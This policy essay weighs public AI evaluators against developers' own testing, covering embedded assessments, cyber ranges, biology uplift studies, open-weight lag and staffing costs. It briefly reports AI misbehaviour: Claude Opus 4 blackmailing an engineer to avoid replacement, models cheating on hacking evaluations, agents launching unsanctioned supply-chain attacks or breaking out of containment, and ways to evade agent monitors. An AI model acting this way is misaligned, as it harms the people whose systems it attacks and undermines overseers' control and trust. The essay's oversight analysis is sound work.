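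Developers do publish results that embarrass them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had made up answers to 33% of the questions in a test about people, against 16% for the older o1. Anthropic disclosed that in one test scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. More recently, OpenAI published the large error in its forecast of calculator hacking. These examples make it unlikely that the companies simply hide bad news, but they don't show how much remains unpublished. None of these findings stopped the model's release, and a company has more reason to withhold a result that would.

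### Who controls the outside evaluators

Outside evaluators might catch what a developer misses or prefers not to report. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier companies still largely control who does the testing, who pays, what the tests cover and what becomes public.

METR depends on donations and, according to its funding update, received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion, and is now assessing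 OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payment that depends on the result. The payment rule is easier to follow, but the Gujarat auditors show why it is not enough. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

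Evaluators need a developer's permission, so more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for independent testing, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Security researchers who look for software flaws already have similar protection.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like" access to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic started giving a METR team this access in October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. METR will examine one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can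 set its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

These arrangements let evaluators see less than an employee can, but much more than they could in a few days with a finished model. The company can also end them whenever it wants. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

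**Publication.** Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Trade secrets are a real problem because details about how a company trained a model may be both commercially valuable and important for judging the model's risks.

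Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI limit what Apollo publishes but do not give it a veto. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A reader may therefore get a conclusion without the evidence behind it, but should know that something is missing.

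METR has worked under similar limits in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) saw the unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were good. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions that its argument depended on. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

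Even so, invited evaluators have published unwelcome findings. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring. It also revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to the runs of its most capable models.

Personal ties are harder to deal with in a contract. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees. Gyges argues that the professional rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for their links to the effective altruism movement.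 Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked together, so a government institute that hires from this group will have some of the same ties.

### What a public tester could fix

An evaluation can mislead because of dishonesty, weak effort or the choice of what to test, and public testing helps with each to a different degree.

Dishonesty means reporting something false or hiding a result that matters, as some Gujarat auditors and Boeing did. There is little evidence that leading AI developers invent test results. A public tester would help prevent this by rerunning some of a company's tests and comparing the scores. It would not need to repeat them all. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only one reading in five. But rerunning tests cannot expose a false claim about how a company trained its model. Exposing such a claim requires internal records and protection for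 whistleblowers.

Weak effort is probably a bigger problem than lying. A developer wants its model to score high on coding and low on weapons, and it can get both results honestly by working much harder on the coding test. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the weapons testing team may be small, face a fixed launch date, and stop once it gets a reassuring score. California's ban on false statements does not cover this, because a company can honestly report the results of a weak test. A public tester can fix the problem, but only if it puts more time and skill into testing dangerous abilities than the company did. A rushed public test would only make the company's reassuring result look more trustworthy.

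A developer can also mislead by choosing what to test, which version of a model to enter or which of many scores to report. A public institute needs access to a model to test it, but with that access it can choose its own questions and test the version people actually use. For example, it can keep testing persuasion after a company stops.

If a developer decides that a worrying result is acceptable, or changes its threshold just before launch, independent testing can show what the company has accepted, but only someone with legal authority can overrule it. Public testing also doesn't help when the whole field lacks a good method. For example, if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, government evaluators may be misled as easily as the company's own.

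## Have public institutes matched or beaten industry evaluations so far?

Public institutes have mostly matched developers at measuring hacking skills. They have also found safeguard weaknesses that a developer had missed, and bad behaviour that readers of a developer's summary would have had little reason to expect. They are behind on anything that only shows up inside a company, and one private firm's hacking test has held up better than AISI's hardest one. Nobody has scored the two sides' predictions against later outcomes, as economists did for the Fed, so the evidence is limited to cases where a public body and a company tested the same model and both published something.

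### The joint tests of 2024

AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint evaluations in late 2024. AISI lists an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both institutes had access to the models beforehand but published the results two to four weeks after release.

The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). The tests showed for the first time that a government could get access to an unreleased model and finish testing it in time, but they revealed little about o1 that OpenAI couldn't have found by running the same challenges itself.

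### Weaknesses in safeguards

The clearest case of a public institute beating a developer is one that OpenAI itself described in September 2025. Earlier that year, CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that nobody could exploit the flaws, but CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI also said that AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

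By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 models and, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found vulnerabilities in every one. But experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier.

Developers usually publish a different measure, the share of attacks that a model refuses. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. AISI's measure is better here because it measures the effort an attacker needs, which is closer to what a minister wants to know.

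It is harder to say whether public testers are better than private ones at getting past safeguards. AISI got past Fable 5's much faster than Trajectory Labs did, but the two attacked different versions and had different goals.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. AISI, which had tested the model before release, found continued improvement on short hacking exercises called "capture the flag" puzzles and a much larger improvement on simulations of a whole attack. The leap seems to have been mainly in carrying out a long plan.

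AISI runs the simulations on cyber ranges, which are artificial computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. It has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the model, which AISI reported completed both ranges the institute had at the time.

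Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. AISI's range could not settle whether Mythos was better at finding flaws in practice, because the range's designers had planted the weaknesses. Going by these three accounts, AISI confirmed part of Anthropic's claim, but neither AISI nor Epoch could confirm all of it.

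AISI did add a like-for-like comparison between companies' models, which Anthropic could not make without access to its competitor's model. Within weeks, AISI had put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same simulations, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of them. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos therefore did not keep this level of skill out of circulation for long.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

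Three organisations have published results on the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reports results from the company's own test, FrontierCyber, which sets goals on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. AISI used Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it has built.

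| Tester | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra's result | Harder tasks left to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit known flaws (ExploitBench) | Perfect score | None |
| Irregular | Break into real systems (FrontierCyber) | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard tasks | Most medium and hard tasks, and all "elite" ones |
| AISI | Take over a simulated company network (Zero Energy) | Solved in all 11 completed runs | None |

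All three agree that Astra was a large step up. Irregular also reported that Astra found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. But only Irregular's test can still show whether another model is better than Astra, because a test on real software is harder to max out than a range, which a model either completes or doesn't.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range it meant to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, advised on it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last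 Ones and no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as about $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI notes that more time or better prompts might have helped it succeed. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high for an attack that costs less than $200.

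The result has several limits, most of which AISI pointed out itself. Its staff tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do. No security team was watching the network, so the test cannot show whether a real company would have noticed the attack. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of how well the models can move through a network, but weak evidence of how well they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

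OpenAI's system card of 17 November had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework. Two weeks later, AISI reported that its own results supported the rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy tests almost exactly this. AISI therefore matched OpenAI's evaluation but did not beat it. Its confirmation was still useful, because a government about to warn thousands of organisations would rather not rely on a vendor's word. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

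Some of this capacity comes from outside government. SpecterOps, a private security company, sells ready-made and custom cyber ranges. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks.

### A disagreement about behaviour

OpenAI and AISI gave rather different impressions of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that Astra was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. In these attacks, the model tampers with software that other people will install, without having been told to.

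Both statements can be true, because a model may break rules less often overall and still be worse in one kind of situation, and a simulation may not match real use. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected the opposite result on a serious kind of attack. If public testing proves worth its cost, it will probably be because of findings like this one.

AISI knew to look for this behaviour because of its own failure. In the summer, one of its test agents attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, and AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It could resume most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026),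 after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs the tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same month as AISI's incident, so the public institute was no better than industry at keeping agents contained.

In July 2026, AISI reported that models cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations, so a high score is weak evidence of hacking ability until someone has read through what the model did. Developers who run similar tests presumably have the same problem.

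AISI has also tested the monitoring that companies use to catch misbehaving agents. In July, three months before METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitors, it published early lessons from attacking those of several companies. METR gave more detail about OpenAI than AISI's summary gave about any one developer. AISI did not say which developer had which weaknesses, which may have been a condition of access.

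### Biology and chemistry

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, includes the institute's most expensive kind of work, comparing models with human experts. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Models passed the experts on biology in 2024 and were up to 60% better by late 2025.

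AISI also ran an uplift study in which non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor than the odds did. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for instance, about 54% of the other group would have.

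In related tests, the models wrote protocols on their own. An AI grader scored these on a ten-point scale, and AISI had some of them tested in a real laboratory, which few benchmarks do. Writing a workable protocol is very different from carrying it out, and AISI does not claim otherwise.

Readers cannot tell from this work whether AISI did better than the developers. The report combines results across models and deliberately avoids comparing particular models or companies, so its figure for a given model cannot be checked against the developer's. Companies might object to a public ranking, and AISI depends on their goodwill for access. But without these comparisons, outsiders cannot see whether the institute ever caught a company underestimating a biological risk.

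### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several organisations have estimated how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which is roughly how much time defenders have to prepare.

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find an older closed model that did about as well and count the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short hacking tasks and with The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

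AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 well but DeepSeek V4-Pro less well. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that range. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

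DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model was about three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI tested the model in spring 2026 on several subjects, using some non-public questions, and estimated a gap of about eight months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that open models trailed by about three months on average.

| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
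|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 | Hacking skills of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks (2026) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4; 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones (2026) | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Almost 7; more than 7 |
| AISI, from other organisations' data (late 2025) | General ability | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI (October 2025) | General ability, average since 2023 | About 3 |
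| CAISI (spring 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro on several subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek (2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro on several subjects | 3 to 6 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Open models do relatively well on short questions and on public benchmarks, which their developers can practise on, and relatively badly on long tasks and unseen questions. This is probably why CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro is higher than DeepSeek's own. CAISI might also have a reason to prefer the larger number, since it works for an administration that wants American models to be ahead, but AISI's range result for the same model supports a higher estimate too.

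An open model's lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is improving. CAISI places models on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at some task would have a chance of about 91% if it were 400 points stronger. An open model 200 points behind the frontier is eight months behind if the frontier gains 25 points a month, but the same gap is only four months if the frontier gains 50. This may explain part of the apparent narrowing since 2025, because AISI found that hacking skills were improving faster than it had first estimated.

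Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored far below the leading American models on ExploitBench. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average.

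On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, so on this measure K3 was only about three months behind. The leading models, though, finished in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten runs is also weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

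Attackers may care about price as much as about skill. At advertised prices, a full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests.

Public institutes have at least matched industry on this question, and they are the main source of evidence on hacking skills. For general ability, Epoch AI offers a usable estimate at a fraction of the cost, so a government that wanted only that estimate would not need its own institute. All of the estimates are based on release dates. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than estimated.

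### Tools that private evaluators now use

AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, free to everyone in April 2024. Inspect handles the routine work of running an evaluation, so evaluators can concentrate on the questions. It sends the questions, gives the model its tools, keeps track of long exchanges and grades the answers. In November 2024 AISI added a library of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released tools for isolating the agents under test and for reading through records of what they did.

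METR has moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, which Epoch AI also uses to run benchmarks. When two groups use the same software, a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect the model or the testers' effort than a quirk of the code. But a bug in shared software could distort everyone's results at once.

The public institute is ahead here. A company has little reason to maintain a free tool that its rivals will use, and a small non-profit may not have the engineers to do so. But public institutes also use ideas from other organizations. AISI adopted METR's method of measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, and AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench tasks that Carnegie Mellon University developed.

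### What the capacity gave ministers

On 15 April 2026 two British ministers warned business leaders about AI-assisted hacking. They wrote in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. The ministers could draw on AISI's own tests of Mythos Preview instead of relying on Anthropic's claims. techUK reported in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at attacks than any it had tested before. According to IFP, officials in Washington were hurriedly assembling a task force in response to the same model.

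The most prominent use of AISI's work so far came in November. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, set out the growing risks in a four-page letter dated 29 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them to publish it, and they did so the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the main passages.

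De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They concluded that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

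Their central judgement begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and gives no probability. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it gives a prime minister little help in deciding how much to spend or how quickly to act, and later events could not easily prove it wrong.

The letter covers some matters that AISI can test and others that it mostly can't. AISI has years of its own evidence about weak safeguards. But companies know best how much AI speeds up their own research, and testing a finished model does not reveal it. On that point AISI probably relied heavily on what developers had published or told it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham also pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis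 directly on their own research the day before the letter's date.

AISI added a judgement from people who have worked with the models and are not selling them. AISI does have a financial interest in its conclusions, since an institute that studies AI risk tends to get more money when ministers worry about it. But its judgement let Burnham tell Parliament what his own officials thought, and weigh that against what the chief executives told him.

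Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because a cyberattack had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham thought the attackers had used AI.

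Evidence does not determine what a government does. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). A better-funded American centre might not have changed his mind.

### Which results become public

The published cases probably make public institutes look better than they are. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 systems, but its own posts had reported results for only about five models by name. If an institute confirmed the developer's findings for 25 models, found something new in five others and published only those five results, it would seem to beat developers every time.

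Companies influence the record too. OpenAI chose to describe the flaws that CAISI and AISI had found, after fixing the serious ones. An institute might find it much harder to publish a finding that a company disputed or a flaw it could not fix. When a company withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, there is no early result to compare with the company's own, so cases where public testing failed for lack of access are missing from the record.

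Public testers keep some of their work secret, so the published record is a poor guide to how often they find something new, and it may understate how much their best findings matter. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and it keeps the details of its high-risk tests private to prevent misuse. The public may never see its most important findings, particularly those about weapons, or any of the NSA's work.

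There is also less evidence from the United States now, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. For models released since the summer of 2026, nearly all public evidence about what a government tester can do comes from AISI.

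## Can governments hire the people and pay for the computing?

Public evaluators recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies whose models they test. They also have to pay for computing power and expert time to run tests that may be out of date within months. The UK has coped with this better than the United States, though higher pay seems to be only part of the reason.

### What each side pays

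Anthropic's compensation costs average $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, according to its updated prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The $1.7 billion total implies a workforce of about 5,300. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

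| Employer | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.28 million | Average cost per employee, third quarter of 2026, scaled up to a year |
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million | Average stock awards, without salary, 2025 |
| US government, ordinary scale | Up to $197,200 | Salary in Washington, 2026 |
| US government, top officials | Up to $253,100 | Salary, 2026 |
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 | Salary with technical allowance, September 2026 |
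| The Alan Turing Institute | £45,505 to £51,465 | Salary for one AI security research post, June 2026 |

Average pay at the companies probably overstates what a typical evaluator gives up, because a few very large packages raise the average and stock can lose its value. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a policy brief for the America First Policy Institute, reports median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Even that is two and a half times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

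The federal limit also means that staff at the highest grade stop getting raises for staying longer. In the pay table from OPM, the government's personnel office, the top five of that grade's ten steps all pay $197,200. Bonuses can raise total pay, but normally not above the salary of the most senior officials, which FederalPay, a website that republishes government pay tables, lists as $253,100. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above that limit. Mahmood adds that recruits from industry often have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, so they lose any future growth in those shares as well as their industry salary.

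The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more than most of the British public sector. Its advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five pay levels. The highest pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, about £21,600 at that level. The lowest level pays £65,000, well above the top of the range for a security research post at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Without the allowance, AISI's lowest level would pay £39,850, less than the bottom of the Turing range.

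At about $1.30 to the pound, AISI's top salary is less than a sixth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. A government could match that average, but a hundred specialists would then cost $128 million a year, compared with $35 million at the $350,000 per person, including overheads, that IFP assumes for an American centre. The $93 million difference is more than IFP's $84 million estimate for the entire centre, and few ministers would want to defend civil service salaries of a million dollars.

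### How AISI hires outside the normal rules

British departments normally have to fill civil service posts through open competition, and most technical staff are on a standard pay framework for digital jobs. AISI has exemptions from both. Its job advertisement says its research posts fall outside the framework because they need deep expertise in frontier AI. AISI may also be able to hire people of any nationality, which would help because many specialists in the field are not British.

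The exemption from competition comes from the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces fair recruitment. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it let AISI use exceptions to the rules while requiring the institute to be open about them. The department has to report details of each appointee, and the Commission publishes the data every six months. The list for April to September 2025, for example, includes AISI's head of testing, on a temporary appointment of 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The Commission considered the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations.

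These exceptions let AISI appoint someone before a company does, but a two-year appointment gives that person a reason to start looking for another job after 18 months. The institute evidently worries about this. In July 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and retention, and the advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, lists "non-standard reward approaches" among the duties.

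### Who joined and who left

AISI has grown quickly, from over 30 technical staff in an early description on its website to more than 100 by 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute has hired senior people from the companies for a small fraction of what those companies pay.

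AISI has also lost staff. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left less than a year after the institute opened. Geoffrey Irving is no longer chief scientist. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ in September 2025 to be interim director, and by November 2026 two directors had replaced him. Headcount shows that AISI can recruit, but it is weak evidence of how long its specialists stay.

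The American centre has had more trouble, especially with its leadership. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. It attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three more senior officials would leave for the White House.

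The government dismissed Burns, CAISI's first director of the year, after he had accepted the job, so low pay was not why the centre lost him. In July, when Transformer described CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, they still included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. With more money, CAISI could presumably have employed more people like him, since AISI had over three times as many staff.

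The US Tech Force, which brings technologists into the federal government for one or two years, also suggests that low pay is only part of the problem. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month after its launch in December 2025, for about 1,000 places. By early June it had brought in ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Expressing interest takes little effort, and probably few of the 35,000 could evaluate a frontier model, but the scheme clearly did not stall for lack of applicants. Federal agencies can already hire AI specialists without the usual ranking procedures, so at least some of the rules that slow hiring must be ones that can be changed without Congress.

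### What the Federal Reserve offers its economists

The Fed has kept a strong research staff for decades without matching Wall Street's pay. Its Board in Washington employs several hundred economists with doctorates. The Board sets its own salaries, outside the ordinary federal scale, and pays them from the central bank's earnings rather than from money Congress votes each year.

The Fed recruits many of its economists straight from their doctorates, in competition with universities. Like academics, they publish research under their own names, with a note that the views are not the Fed's. Publishing keeps a university career open to them. Those who stay can move up through several ranks of economist and then into management.

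Freedom to publish is the easiest part of this for an AI institute to copy. AISI's advertisement promises opportunities to publish, along with early access to frontier models and research "without product pressure". CAISI, by contrast, has reportedly been told to stop publishing its test findings, and Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about those reports. Scientists whose work stays secret have little to show their next employer, so such a ban would probably make recruitment harder.

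Governments could also create a separate pay scale, and AISI already has something close to one. For the United States, Mahmood suggests copying a Pentagon programme that hires a limited number of experts outside normal pay ranges, and giving each agency head up to 20 such posts. Transformer reports that a bill in Congress would write the centre into law. That would not raise salaries much, but it would make a career there less risky.

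The Fed's practice of hiring new PhDs and promoting them over ten years is harder for an AI institute to copy quickly. The Fed's main rivals for new economists are universities, which pay roughly comparable salaries, whereas a new PhD in machine learning can choose an AI company that pays several times as much and has far more computing power. AI methods also change so fast that ten years in government might leave a specialist out of date. A mixed staff seems more realistic, with a permanent core to keep the tests comparable and a steady flow of people on two-year terms who know how the companies currently work.

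### What an evaluation costs

The table gives a rough cost estimate for one demanding test, AISI's Zero Energy cyber range. It uses the published building time, run counts and median costs for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It prices staff at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, or about $168 an hour. The team sizes and human baseline are assumptions because AISI has not given them.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
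|---|---|---|
| Building the test | 4 engineers for 5 months | $583,000 |
| Human baseline | 5 security experts for 40 hours each | $34,000 |
| Running the test and reading the results | 2 people for 2 weeks | $27,000 |
| Model usage | 11 runs at $429 and 12 at $168 | $7,000 |
| Total | | $651,000 |

Building the range accounts for about 90% of the total cost, and model usage for about 1%. Once the range exists, testing another model costs only about $17,000, so the average cost per model depends mostly on how many models the range can tell apart. AISI ran at least three models through Zero Energy, which works out at about $220,000 each. If the range had stayed difficult for 20 models, the cost would have been about $48,000 each. The range still has some use, because AISI can watch for the first open-weight model to solve it.

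Uplift studies can cost more because they need many participants, especially to show that a model gives little help. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%, an evaluator needs about 30 people in each group. To detect a rise to 30%, it needs about 290. At $800 for two days of each person's time, the smaller study costs about $50,000 and the larger one $460,000, before any laboratory work.

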